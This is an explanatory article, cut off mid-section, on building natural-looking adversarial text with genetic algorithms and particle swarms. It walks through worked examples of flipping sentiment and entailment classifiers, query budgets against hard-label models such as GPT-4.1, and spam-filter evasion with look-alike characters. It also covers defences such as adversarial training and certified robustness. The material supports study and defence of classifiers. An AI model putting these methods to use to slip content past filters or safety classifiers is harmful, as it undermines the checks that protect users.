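# Natural adversarial text from genetic algorithms and generative adversarial networks: how it is made, what it costs and how far it can be aimed

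## What adversarial text is and what "natural" means

An adversarial text is an input that a person reads correctly and a language-processing model gets wrong. Researchers usually make one by taking a text that the model handles well and changing a few words until the model's answer changes but a human reader's doesn't. They call the model under attack the victim model. A spammer might want one such text to get past a filter, while an engineer might want a thousand to find out where the filter fails.

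The hard part is making the altered text read like something a person would write, and two families of methods attempt it. One uses a genetic algorithm to improve a population of edited sentences over many rounds. The other searches among the sentences a generative model can produce. The first methods of this second kind used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other.

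*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a film review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". A small neural network trained to sort reviews by sentiment labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed two of the "terribles" to "horrific" and the third to "horrifying", and replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". After those five changes, the same network labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though a person would still read it as negative. The changes also made the text slightly ungrammatical, since "the one part I regarded slightly funny" needs an "as" after "regarded".

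### Why the method used on images fails on text

Most of the early work on adversarial inputs dealt with images, where there is a cheap and general recipe. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which a change to that pixel makes the error larger. Then they move all the pixels at once by the same tiny amount ε:

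η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the error and η the change added to the image. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so the altered picture looks the same as the original. The attack works because the tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, and for an image n is many thousands.

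When an attacker changes the words of a text, the reader can see the change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Changes to character codes are an exception. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes attacks that insert non-printing characters or replace letters with look-alikes that have different codes, and the altered messages looked identical to the originals on Android and iOS phones.

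An attacker also can't rely on the gradient to choose new words. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "terrible" leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any word. Rounding to the nearest word probably gives "terrible" again, and a step large enough to avoid this may lead to an unrelated word. Alzantot and colleagues add that even replacing every word with a close neighbour would fail, because swaps that ignore syntax produce odd-looking sentences.

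Gradients still have some use. *HotFlip* (2017) encodes each token (a character or a word) as a row of zeros with a single one, and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement of one token with another would do the most damage. Swapping whole tokens avoids landing between words, but the method needs the model's weights and does little for readability. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on large language models, reports that gradient methods remain less effective on discrete text and that automatic optimisers typically produce gibberish. Genetic algorithms avoid the difficulty of applying gradients to text because they only need a way to score finished sentences.

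### The four parts of an attack

Published attacks look more different than they are. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, built a software library that reproduces sixteen of them from interchangeable components of four kinds. Applied to the film review, the four are:

- The goal, which fixes when the attack has succeeded. Here the network must label a negative review positive.
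- The constraints, which rule out candidates that stray too far from the original. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the words, and used a language model to discard replacements that did not fit the surrounding text.
- The allowed changes, which define a single edit. Here an edit swaps one word for one of its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding adjusted to keep synonyms close together.
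- The search method, which picks the edits to try and the order to try them in. Here it is a genetic algorithm.

A search method is necessary because a text has too many possible altered versions to try them all. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, according to *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). The + 1 counts the option of leaving a word unchanged. With eight substitutes per word, a nine-word sentence has 387,420,488 altered versions, and a hundred-word review has about 10^95. Constraints rule out a great many of these, but far too many remain to check one by one.

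Keeping the four parts separate also guards against a common mistake in reading results. Looser constraints allow more candidates, which makes an attack more likely to find one that works, even with a clumsy search. A higher success rate may therefore just reflect a lower standard for acceptable text. For example, TextFooler, an attack that replaces words one at a time in order of importance, had a higher reported success rate than the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

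### What the attacker can see, and what a query costs

In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the victim model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in text and see the output, and how much the model returns matters a lot. With score-based access (many papers call it "soft-label"), the model returns a probability for each label. With hard-label access, it returns only the top label.

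The difference matters most while an attack is still failing. Suppose one swap takes the film review from 78% negative to 70%. The label has not changed, but an attacker who sees the scores knows the swap helped and can build on it. An attacker with hard-label access gets "negative" both times and can't tell that the swap helped.

Alzantot and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model's confidence scores, but Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that most real-world interfaces do not provide them. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) treats GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as hard-label victims because its attackers get only the models' final predictions.

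Researchers measure the effort of a black-box attack in queries. Each query consists of sending the victim one input and reading its answer. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a stand-in for running time. Guo and colleagues add that queries cost money and that a flood of nearly identical inputs can expose the attacker. Recent work therefore tends to set a query limit in advance. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-label attacks at 100 queries per text, on victims ranging from older classifiers to the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

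### Two recurring tasks

Many of these experiments use one of two datasets, and the differences between them explain a good deal about the results.

The first is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, a collection of film reviews from the website IMDB, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The model has to label each review positive or negative. The "terrible acting" review is a typical case. The dataset's documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, defines a negative review as one that gave the film 4 out of 10 or less, and a positive review as one that gave it 7 or more. The compilers left out reviews with scores in between, so the correct label is rarely in doubt.

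The second task is textual entailment: given one sentence, the premise, decide what follows about another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) for it, with 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are almost all photo captions. Crowd workers, who saw the caption but not the photo, wrote one hypothesis for each of three labels. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these models:

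| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment (definitely true) |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral (might be true) |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction (definitely false) |

An attacker can change far fewer words in SNLI than in film reviews. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the hypothesis, which averages nine words, and allowed edits to at most a quarter of it, or two words at the average length. In their film reviews, which they cut to 100 words, they could change up to twenty.

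The labels are also less certain. Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of the pairs labelled by five people each, counting the original writer, and all five agreed on only 58% of them. Agreement was weakest on "neutral". So when an edit changes a victim model's answer from entailment to neutral, some human readers might change their answers too.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Write f(x) for the label that the victim gives to a text x, and x′ for the altered text. An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim gives any other label:

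f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A targeted attack succeeds only when the victim gives a particular wrong label t, which the attacker chose beforehand:

f(x′) = t, where t ≠ f(x)

For film reviews the two conditions are the same, because a review no longer labelled "negative" has to be labelled "positive". They differ on SNLI, where an attacker who wants a true hypothesis labelled "contradiction" fails if the victim model switches to "neutral".

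The two goals also give a score-based search different quantities to maximize. Let F_y(x′) be the probability that the victim gives to the correct label y. An untargeted search tries to raise 1 − F_y(x′), regardless of which other labels gain probability. A targeted search tries to raise F_t(x′), the probability of the chosen label t. One of Alzantot and colleagues' entailment examples pairs the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" with the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis moved the victim from entailment, at 86%, to contradiction, at 43%. Contradiction could win with 43% because the task has three labels; with two, the winning label needs at least 50%.

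Neither formula guarantees that the victim model has made a mistake. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" throughout the film review will probably flip the label, as it should. Yoo and colleagues state the missing assumption that x′ must have the same correct label as x. Only the constraints ensure that this is true.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed altered texts to 378 people. An altered text has what they call validity if readers still give it its original label. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

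### Three senses of "natural"

Papers in this field use "natural" for at least three properties: keeping the original meaning, being grammatical and not looking altered. A sentence can have one without the others, as Morris and colleagues show with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "compare" to "compares" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" keeps the line fluent but changes its meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but a reader who knows when Shakespeare lived will suspect that someone has altered it.

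"Natural" can mean that a text is grammatical and fluent, which researchers often estimate with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. It can also mean that the text stays close in meaning to an original, or that it is likely to occur in real data.

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) base their method on likelihood. They treat real texts as draws from an underlying distribution and look for the nearest text from that distribution that changes the victim's answer. They object that earlier attacks find worst-case inputs that a classifier is unlikely to meet in use, so finding them gives little insight into how it behaves. That matters to an engineer, but a spammer can use an untypical message as long as people understand it and don't grow suspicious. How much suspicion matters depends on the readers. Morris and colleagues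 give the example of people who download a pirated PDF, who know that someone has altered the file and don't care. Dyrmishi and colleagues use "naturalness" to mean whether readers believe that a human wrote the text, which is closer to the spammer's concern.

The choice of method tends to determine which kind of naturalness is easier to achieve. Swapping synonyms keeps an attack near the original meaning but makes it less fluent, as with "regarded slightly funny". A GAN trained on real sentences produces fluent text but is weaker at preserving the original meaning. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a man grilling and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog." Against the most accurate of their three entailment classifiers, the search returned "A man is winning a race." This sentence is fluent and would fit in SNLI, but it no longer mentions a dog or walking.

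## How a genetic algorithm rewrites a sentence

A genetic algorithm searches for a solution by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates and replaces it each round, or generation. In the attack that Alzantot and colleagues designed, every candidate is an altered version of the same text, and its fitness is the probability that the victim model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. Crossover mixes the words of two parents into a child, and mutation then changes one more word of the child.

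A subroutine called Perturb makes the individual word changes. The genetic algorithm that calls it selects which texts to change and combines the results.

### Changing a single word

Perturb takes a text, either the original or an already altered version, and picks one of its words at random. Words with more possible replacements come up more often. If word i has nᵢ neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the attacker's word embedding, then

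P(word i) = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

The algorithm picks a word with eight close neighbours for replacement four times as often as a word with two. It never picks common articles and prepositions, or words with no close neighbours. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted 24,389 words with no close neighbours in a vocabulary of 50,000.

Perturb then chooses the replacement in four steps:

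1. It lists the eight nearest neighbours of the word (N = 8) and drops any that lie farther away than 0.5.
2. It tries each remaining neighbour in the text and keeps the four (K = 4) that a language model finds likeliest in the surrounding context.
3. It sends the four resulting texts to the victim and reads the probability of the target label for each.
4. It returns the text with the highest probability.

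Only the third step involves the victim model. The attacker supplies the embedding and the language model, and the embedding does not have to resemble the one inside the victim model.

Only the choice of word is random. Given the same text and word, Perturb always returns the same replacement. A textbook genetic algorithm makes mutations without checking whether they help, whereas Perturb chooses the best of four options. The method is therefore partly a greedy search, which takes the best immediate step each time.

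When none of the four replacements raises the target probability, OpenAttack, a software library of text attacks, leaves the text unchanged. TextAttack's *Genetic Algorithm Word Swap* instead tries other words until a swap helps or it runs out of words.

### Why the neighbours are mostly synonyms

The distances in the first step come from GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings learned from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Opposites tend to appear in the same contexts, so they end up close together in such embeddings. For example, someone can call a restaurant "expensive" or "inexpensive" in otherwise identical sentences. Swapping one for the other could change the correct label, which would ruin the attack.

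Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, fixed much of this by adjusting the finished vectors with the help of a thesaurus. Their lists gave the nearest neighbours below before and after the adjustment:

| Word | In the original GloVe vectors | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
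| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting starts from 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so d is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It then moves the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible. With d for the old distance and d′ for the new one, the penalties are:

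- max(0, 1 − d′) for each pair of antonyms, which pushes them apart until they are perpendicular.
- d′ for each pair of synonyms, which pulls them together.
- max(0, d′ − d) for each pair of words that were close neighbours to begin with, which discourages them from drifting apart.

The last penalty preserves what GloVe learned from ordinary text. It also spreads the corrections to words in neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 of the worst errors in another set of vectors and found that counter-fitting had fixed eight, five of which involved word pairs that were not in the lists. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

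Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation between GloVe's word distances and people's judgements of similarity from 0.41 to 0.58 on the SimLex-999 test. An average human judge reaches 0.78, so the neighbours are still imperfect. Perturb also needs the language model because words that are close in meaning can't always replace each other in a sentence. For example, "afford" is close to "expensive" but can't replace it.

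Even if each neighbour is a good substitute, the meaning can drift when the attack swaps the same word more than once, because a neighbour of a neighbour may not be close to the original word. Jia and colleagues followed all such chains through their 50,000-word vocabulary and found 19,122 words linked in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The original attack permits repeated swaps and looks up the neighbours of the current word. Jia and colleagues allowed only one swap per word in their own version, and TextAttack does the same.

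### From one changed word to many

The attack begins by running Perturb on the original text 60 times (S = 60). This gives a first population of 60 texts, each with one changed word. Every generation then goes as follows:

1. The attacker queries the victim on each member of the population. The fitness Fᵢ of member i is the probability of the target label.
2. If the victim gives the fittest member the target label, the search stops and returns that text.
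3. Otherwise, the fittest member goes into the next population unchanged.
4. Children fill the other 59 places. For each child, the algorithm draws two parents, and member i has a chance of Fᵢ / Σⱼ Fⱼ in each draw. Crossover goes through the text word by word and takes each word from one parent or the other, with equal probability. Perturb then changes one word of the result.

Keeping the fittest member means the best score in the population can never fall. The search stops after 20 generations (G = 20) if it has not succeeded. Alzantot and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than the permitted share of words.

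### One generation by hand

Suppose a 100-word film review contains the sentence "The plot was terrible and the actors looked bored", and the attacker wants the victim to label the review positive. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a population of four instead of 60 and makes all the changes in this sentence. The probabilities are invented.

| Member | Change | Probability of "positive" | Chance of selection in each draw |
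|---|---|---|---|
| A | plot → story | 0.10 | 10% |
| B | looked → seemed | 0.20 | 20% |
| C | actors → performers | 0.30 | 30% |
| D | terrible → horrific | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns match only because these four probabilities happen to add up to 1. If all of them were half as large, the chances of selection would be the same. No member reaches 0.5, so the search continues. D goes into the next population unchanged, and the algorithm has to produce three children.

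The algorithm draws two parents independently for each child. D has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of being at least one of them, and A has a 1% chance of being both. The chance of drawing the same member twice is 30% (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16), in which case crossover just copies that member. With 60 members of similar fitness, the chance of a repeat would be less than 2%.

Say the draw gives B and D. They differ in two places, so crossover has four equally likely results. The child can have both changes, only "horrific", only "seemed", or neither, which restores the original sentence. Suppose it gets both and reads "The plot was horrific and the actors seemed bored."

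Perturb then mutates the child. It picks the word "bored", and four neighbours pass the language model's filter: "weary", "tired", "jaded" and "uninterested". The victim model gives the four versions probabilities of 0.53, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.39 for "positive", so Perturb returns the first, "The plot was horrific and the actors seemed weary." At the start of the next generation, the algorithm stops because this text is already labelled "positive", with three of its 100 words changed.

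Small differences in the selection rule can matter more than this example suggests. OpenAttack selects parents in proportion to fitness, as the original does. TextAttack uses a softmax, which divides each score by 0.3, takes the exponential and converts the results into probabilities. For A to D, this gives 14%, 20%, 28% and 38%, which is not very different from plain proportion. But at the start of an attack on a confident victim, two members might score 0.01 and 0.04. Plain proportion makes the better one four times as likely to be selected, while the softmax makes it only about 10% more likely.

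Crossover also weakens the language model check. The model checks each replacement in the context where Perturb first makes it, but crossover can then put two replacements side by side that were never checked together. TextAttack can check each child as well and retry the crossover if the child breaks a constraint, but its recipe for reproducing this attack turns that option off.

### How often it worked

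Alzantot and colleagues attacked two small neural networks they had trained themselves. The film-review model was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and labelled 90% of the test reviews correctly. The entailment model added up the embeddings of the words in each sentence and passed the two sums through three further layers. It was right 83% of the time. The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 reviews and 500 entailment pairs that the models had labelled correctly.

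| Attack | Success rate | Words changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, film reviews | 97% | 14.7% |
| Perturb alone, repeated, film reviews | 52% | 19% |
| Genetic algorithm, entailment | 70% | 23% |

The middle row is the most informative because repeating Perturb on a single text uses the same neighbours, language model and way of choosing the best replacement as the genetic algorithm. The algorithm succeeded almost twice as often and changed fewer words.

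Crossover probably accounts for some of that. It can combine two useful swaps from different texts in one step, as it did with B and D. It can also undo changes, because where one parent has a new word and the other has the original, the child gets the original half the time. If both parents have ten changed words, their children have ten on average before mutation, and selection favours the children whose changes are most effective. When Perturb works alone, an early swap that proves to be of little use usually stays in the text and counts towards the 20% limit.

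However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crossover. The genetic algorithm also keeps 60 candidates at a time and can query the victim model many more times. A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries, or run the genetic algorithm without crossover. Alzantot and colleagues did neither, so their result supports the combination of population, selection and crossover.

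The successful texts vary a lot in quality. One review called the idea of a film "trite", and the victim model rated it only 50.5% negative. Replacing "trite" with "petty" changed the rating to 63% positive, though the two words don't mean the same thing. Another review needed nine changes, which turned an "increasingly stupid" franchise into a "steadily daft" one. In a third, "quite honestly" became "utterly frankly", which is an odd phrase even though each word is a plausible synonym.

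### Why nine-word hypotheses are harder

Alzantot and colleagues attributed the lower success rate on entailment to how short the hypotheses are. They did not report a success rate for Perturb alone on this task because it never succeeded within the limit on changes.

A short sentence gives the attack far fewer versions to search than a long review does. With eight substitutes per word and at most two changes, a nine-word hypothesis has 72 versions with one changed word and 2,304 with two. A 100-word review with up to twenty changes has more than 10³⁸. Perturb also always makes the same replacement for a given word in a given text, so running it 60 times on a nine-word sentence produces at most nine different texts. A child that inherits one change from each parent and then mutates has three changes, which is over the limit.

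The successful attacks changed 23% of the hypothesis on average, so most of them must have changed nearly as many words as they were allowed to. But the two tasks differed in more than length. The victim models were different, and on entailment the attack had to reach a specific one of the two wrong labels.

Short sentences also make it harder to preserve the correct label. In one pair, the premise describes a girl in yellow shorts fishing at a pond, and the hypothesis is "A girl wearing a dress looks off a cliff." The attack changed "dress" to "skirt" and "cliff" to "ravine", and the victim model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The new prediction is clearly wrong, since the girl is wearing shorts. But a skirt is not a dress, so with a different premise the same swap could change the correct label.

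In another pair, people "holding up signs of protest" became people "holding up signals of protest". "Signal" is a synonym of "sign", but not of the kind people carry at a demonstration. An embedding with one vector per word doesn't distinguish the two senses, and the language model evidently didn't filter out this substitution.

### What readers thought of the altered reviews

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews as positive or negative. The volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. If that figure holds for all the successful attacks, then about 90% of attempts (0.97 × 0.923) produced a text that fooled the model but that a typical reader would still give its original label.

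It's hard to tell how many of the mismatches the attack caused, because people sometimes disagree about unaltered reviews too, and the study gives no comparable figure for those. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher figure, 98.3%, from three volunteers who labelled 40 reviews altered by the same genetic attack. But these came from reviews on which two other attacks had also succeeded, which may have been easier cases.

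The volunteers in the original study also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals, rating each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, but that seems to understate it, since the midpoint of the scale is 2.5. Readers could evidently tell that much had changed, even though they still understood the reviewer's opinion.

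There was no such study for entailment, where Zhang and colleagues found some glaring mistakes. The genetic attack turned "empty trash cans" into "empties trash cans" and "a male" into "a masculine". Both new words are related to the originals but have the wrong grammatical form.

### Does training on the altered texts help?

An obvious defence is to add adversarial texts, with their correct labels, to the victim's training data. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the 25,000 in the training set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model labelled almost all of those 1,000 texts correctly, but a fresh attack on the test reviews worked as well as before. The model seems to have learned little from the added texts beyond how to label them. Alzantot and colleagues took this as a sign that their attack produces varied texts.

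Later experiments show that this conclusion was too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a film-review model and then attacked it again:

| Texts added to the training data | Success rate of the genetic attack |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| From the genetic attack | 93.8% |
| From the black-box attack of Zhang and colleagues | 93.0% |
| From their white-box attack | 92.4% |

Their own attacks try one edit at a time and accept or reject it at random, favoring edits that keep the text fluent and make the wrong label more likely. They argue that fluent texts make better training material because a model can learn to recognize clumsy sentences as a separate group without changing how it treats normal ones. The results in the table fit that argument, but the gap between 93.8% and 92.4% is small enough to be chance.

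Retraining helped a little, raising the share of attacks that failed from 1.3% to between 6.2% and 7.6%. The protection didn't extend to the black-box attack of Zhang and colleagues, whose success rate rose slightly, from 98.7% to 99.6%, after retraining on texts from the genetic attack.

Jia and colleagues added four versions of every review to the training data, each with randomly chosen substitutions. This raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 7–10%, depending on the type of model, to 33–35%. Adding up to 64 versions of each review still did not produce a highly robust model. The researchers calculated that the median review has 10³¹ possible versions under their substitution rules, so any fixed set of extra texts covers almost none of them.

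To avoid listing every version, they drew a box in the embedding space for each word, containing the word and all its substitutes. They then calculated the range of outputs that the network could produce from any point in those boxes, which gives an upper limit on the error for every combination of substitutes. Training the network to lower that limit brought their best model's accuracy under the genetic attack to 75.0%. It also guaranteed that, for 74.2% of the test reviews, no combination of the permitted substitutes could change the answer. However, it reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

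A defender can also generate new adversarial inputs at every training step. Jia and colleagues considered this far too slow with a search like the genetic algorithm. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, made it practical by using gradients, which a defender can compute because they have the model's weights. They replace each word's vector with a weighted blend of its substitutes' vectors and use the gradient to find the blend that does the most harm. An extra term in the formula pushes each blend towards a single real word. The method raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 1.0% to 79.0%.

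Researchers still use the 2018 genetic attack to test new defences. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits how sharply a model's output can respond to changes in its input. It reports 85.6% accuracy on film reviews under the attack, compared with 1.6% for the same kind of model with ordinary training. The best earlier defence in its comparison, from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), scored 77.8%.

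That improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 test counts only reviews that the model labelled correctly before the attack. The 2025 paper mentions no such restriction, and the newer comparison reuses its figures unchanged. The new model labels 88.4% of unaltered reviews correctly, and 85.6% of those is about 76% of all reviews. That would be no better than the 2025 result if the 2025 test covered every review.

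The attack may also have been weaker than the original. Bouri and colleagues ran OpenAttack's version, which has a default population of 20 instead of 60. But that version lacks the language-model filter, so it has more replacements to choose from.

All these defences depend on knowing roughly which substitutions to expect, but Bouri and Saoud point out that a real attacker doesn't have to choose words from the defender's list of synonyms.

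## What later population-based attacks changed

Other researchers soon began to change parts of the 2018 genetic attack, including the rule for which words can be substituted, the way candidates move, the fitness score and how much information the attack needs from the victim model. Some of these changes mattered much more than others. The search algorithm was probably not the most important part, though it usually gets the most attention.

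### Comparing each swap with the original word

The 2018 attack can swap the same word repeatedly, which can make the text drift from its original meaning. For example, "excellent" in a film review might become "good", then "decent", "passable" and finally "mediocre". Each word is a fair substitute for the one before it, so every swap is allowed, but the review no longer praises the film. If the victim model then changes its label, the new label is arguably correct.

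The geometry of the embedding allows repeated swaps to lead from a word to its opposite. Counter-fitting puts opposites only about a right angle apart. If the vectors have length 1, a swap across the permitted distance of 0.5 turns the direction by about 29 degrees, so four in a row can turn it by more than 90. Repeated swaps are also likely, since an attack that picks 15 words at random from a 100-word review has about a two-in-three chance of picking some word more than once.

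To prevent this drift, Jia and colleagues limited each word to one swap and listed its substitutes once, from the original text. "Mediocre" can then replace "excellent" only if the two words are themselves close neighbours. Keeping the lists fixed during the search also makes the set of reachable texts well defined, which Jia and colleagues needed for their guarantee of robustness. In the 2018 attack, that set is hard to define because one swap can permit or rule out another.

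They also used a faster language model. The 2018 model was so slow that it scored each substitute using only one word on either side, while the new one uses six. A substitute passes if it lowers the log-probability of that stretch of text by no more than 5, which makes the text at most about 150 times less likely. The model scores each substitute with the original words around it, so it never scores two substitutes together.

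The stricter rules left the attack strong on film reviews but may have weakened it on entailment. There, it reduced the accuracy of a simple model, much like the one attacked in 2018, from 83% to 40.5%, so it succeeded on about half of the pairs that the model had labelled correctly. The original attack succeeded on 70%, even though it used half as many generations and had to produce a particular wrong label, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

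Fixed lists don't help when the first substitute is poor. Jia and colleagues published altered reviews in which a "beautiful" movie became "handsome" and the "worst" writing became the "toughest".

### Substitutes that share units of meaning

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the source of substitute words and the search method. The substitutes come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. HowNet describes each sense of a word separately. One word can replace another if both are the same part of speech and any sense of one has the same sememes as any sense of the other.

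This produces much longer lists, with an average of 13.9 substitutes per word in film reviews, compared with 3.4 from the 2018 method and 3.6 from the thesaurus WordNet. For "pie", WordNet gave no substitutes, and the embedding gave "tart", "pizza", "apple", "cake", "cheesecake" and the unrelated "shoemaker". HowNet gave 63, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate".

Words with the same sememes, such as "ham" and "pie", share something closer to a category than a meaning, although Zang and colleagues argue that they should mean the same thing. Swapping such words does little harm in a film review, where the kind of food rarely affects whether the reviewer liked the film. But in an entailment pair, changing "pie" to "ham" can easily make a true hypothesis false.

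### Moving a swarm through a sentence

The new search method was particle swarm optimization, which imitates a flock of birds. Normally, particles move through a continuous space, each drawn towards the best point it has visited and the best point any particle has visited. Text is not continuous, so Zang and colleagues redefined position and velocity. A particle's position is one version of the text. Its velocity is a list of numbers, one per word, which set the probability that each word changes.

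The search starts with 60 particles, each with one random substitution, and runs for up to 20 rounds. In every round:

1. The attacker queries the victim on each particle's text and reads the probability of the target label. The algorithm updates each particle's personal best and the best text found by the whole swarm. If any text gets the target label, the search stops.
2. The algorithm updates the velocities.
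3. Each particle may move towards its personal best. If it does, it copies each word from that text with a probability that depends on the word's velocity.
4. Each particle may then move towards the swarm's best text in the same way.
5. A random mutation may change one more word. The chance is 80% if the text has 10% of its words changed, and zero once half are changed.

Suppose a particle is the sentence "The story was terrible and the actors looked bored". Its personal best has "plot" and "performers", and the swarm's best has "plot", "horrific" and "actors". The particle might copy "plot" and "performers" in step 3 and "horrific" in step 4, giving "The plot was horrific and the performers looked bored". This combines useful changes from both, much as crossover does. Unlike a genetic algorithm, which discards most of its population each round, the swarm method keeps every particle and records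 the best version of each.

During the search, a particle's chance of moving toward its own best text falls from 80% to 20%, while its chance of moving toward the swarm's best rises from 20% to 80%. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the swarm's best text later.

The velocity formula is:

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(a + b)

Here ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a compares the particle's current word with its personal best, and b compares it with the swarm's best. The paper sets a and b to +1 when the words match and −1 when they differ. A sigmoid function then converts v into the probability that the word changes. The signs appear to be reversed, because a word that kept differing from both bests would settle at v = −2 and have only a 12% chance of changing. Swapping the signs would raise that chance to 88%, as needed for the search to move towards good texts.

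### How much the swarm helped

According to Yoo and colleagues, papers in this field tend to present the search algorithm as their key contribution. Zang and colleagues tested different combinations of word substitutes and search methods, so their results can be used to check how much the algorithm matters. The victim model in the table below is BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text and then adapted to each task. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, averaging 17 words.

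| Substitutes | Search | IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | SNLI entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| WordNet synonyms | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet synonyms | Swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Sememes | Swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

With WordNet synonyms, switching from the genetic algorithm to the swarm raised the success rate on the two short-text tasks by 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points across BERT and a second victim model. Keeping the swarm but switching from synonyms to sememes raised it by 10.3 to 16.3 points. The longer lists of substitutes therefore seem to have mattered more than the search method. The table omits the swarm with embedding neighbours and the genetic algorithm with sememes because the paper gives identical figures for both, presumably by mistake.

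The full new attack also did better than the 2018 attack on automatic measures of quality. Against BERT, it changed 3.7% of the words in film reviews instead of 7.4%, and grammatical errors rose by 1.6% instead of 4.2%. But tests with human readers found no statistically significant difference between the attacks, either in how often readers gave the texts their original label or in how natural the texts seemed. Readers gave the original label to 72.0% of the new attack's SST-2 texts and 74.5% of the 2018 attack's, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences.

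Even so, more of the new attack's attempts ended in a text that was both successful and valid. Multiplying success rate by validity gives about 66% for the new attack and 49% for the genetic one. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's embedding and language-model rules, its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%, so the product dropped slightly, to 47%.

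Validity also affected how useful the texts were for defence. Zang and colleagues retrained a victim model on 692 of their altered sentences, which lowered the new attack's success rate by 2.9 points. When they retrained it on 692 sentences they had picked by hand as valid, the rate fell by 4.3 points.

### Starting from a text that already fools the victim

The swarm and the 2018 genetic algorithm both need the victim's probabilities to guide them while every text still fails.

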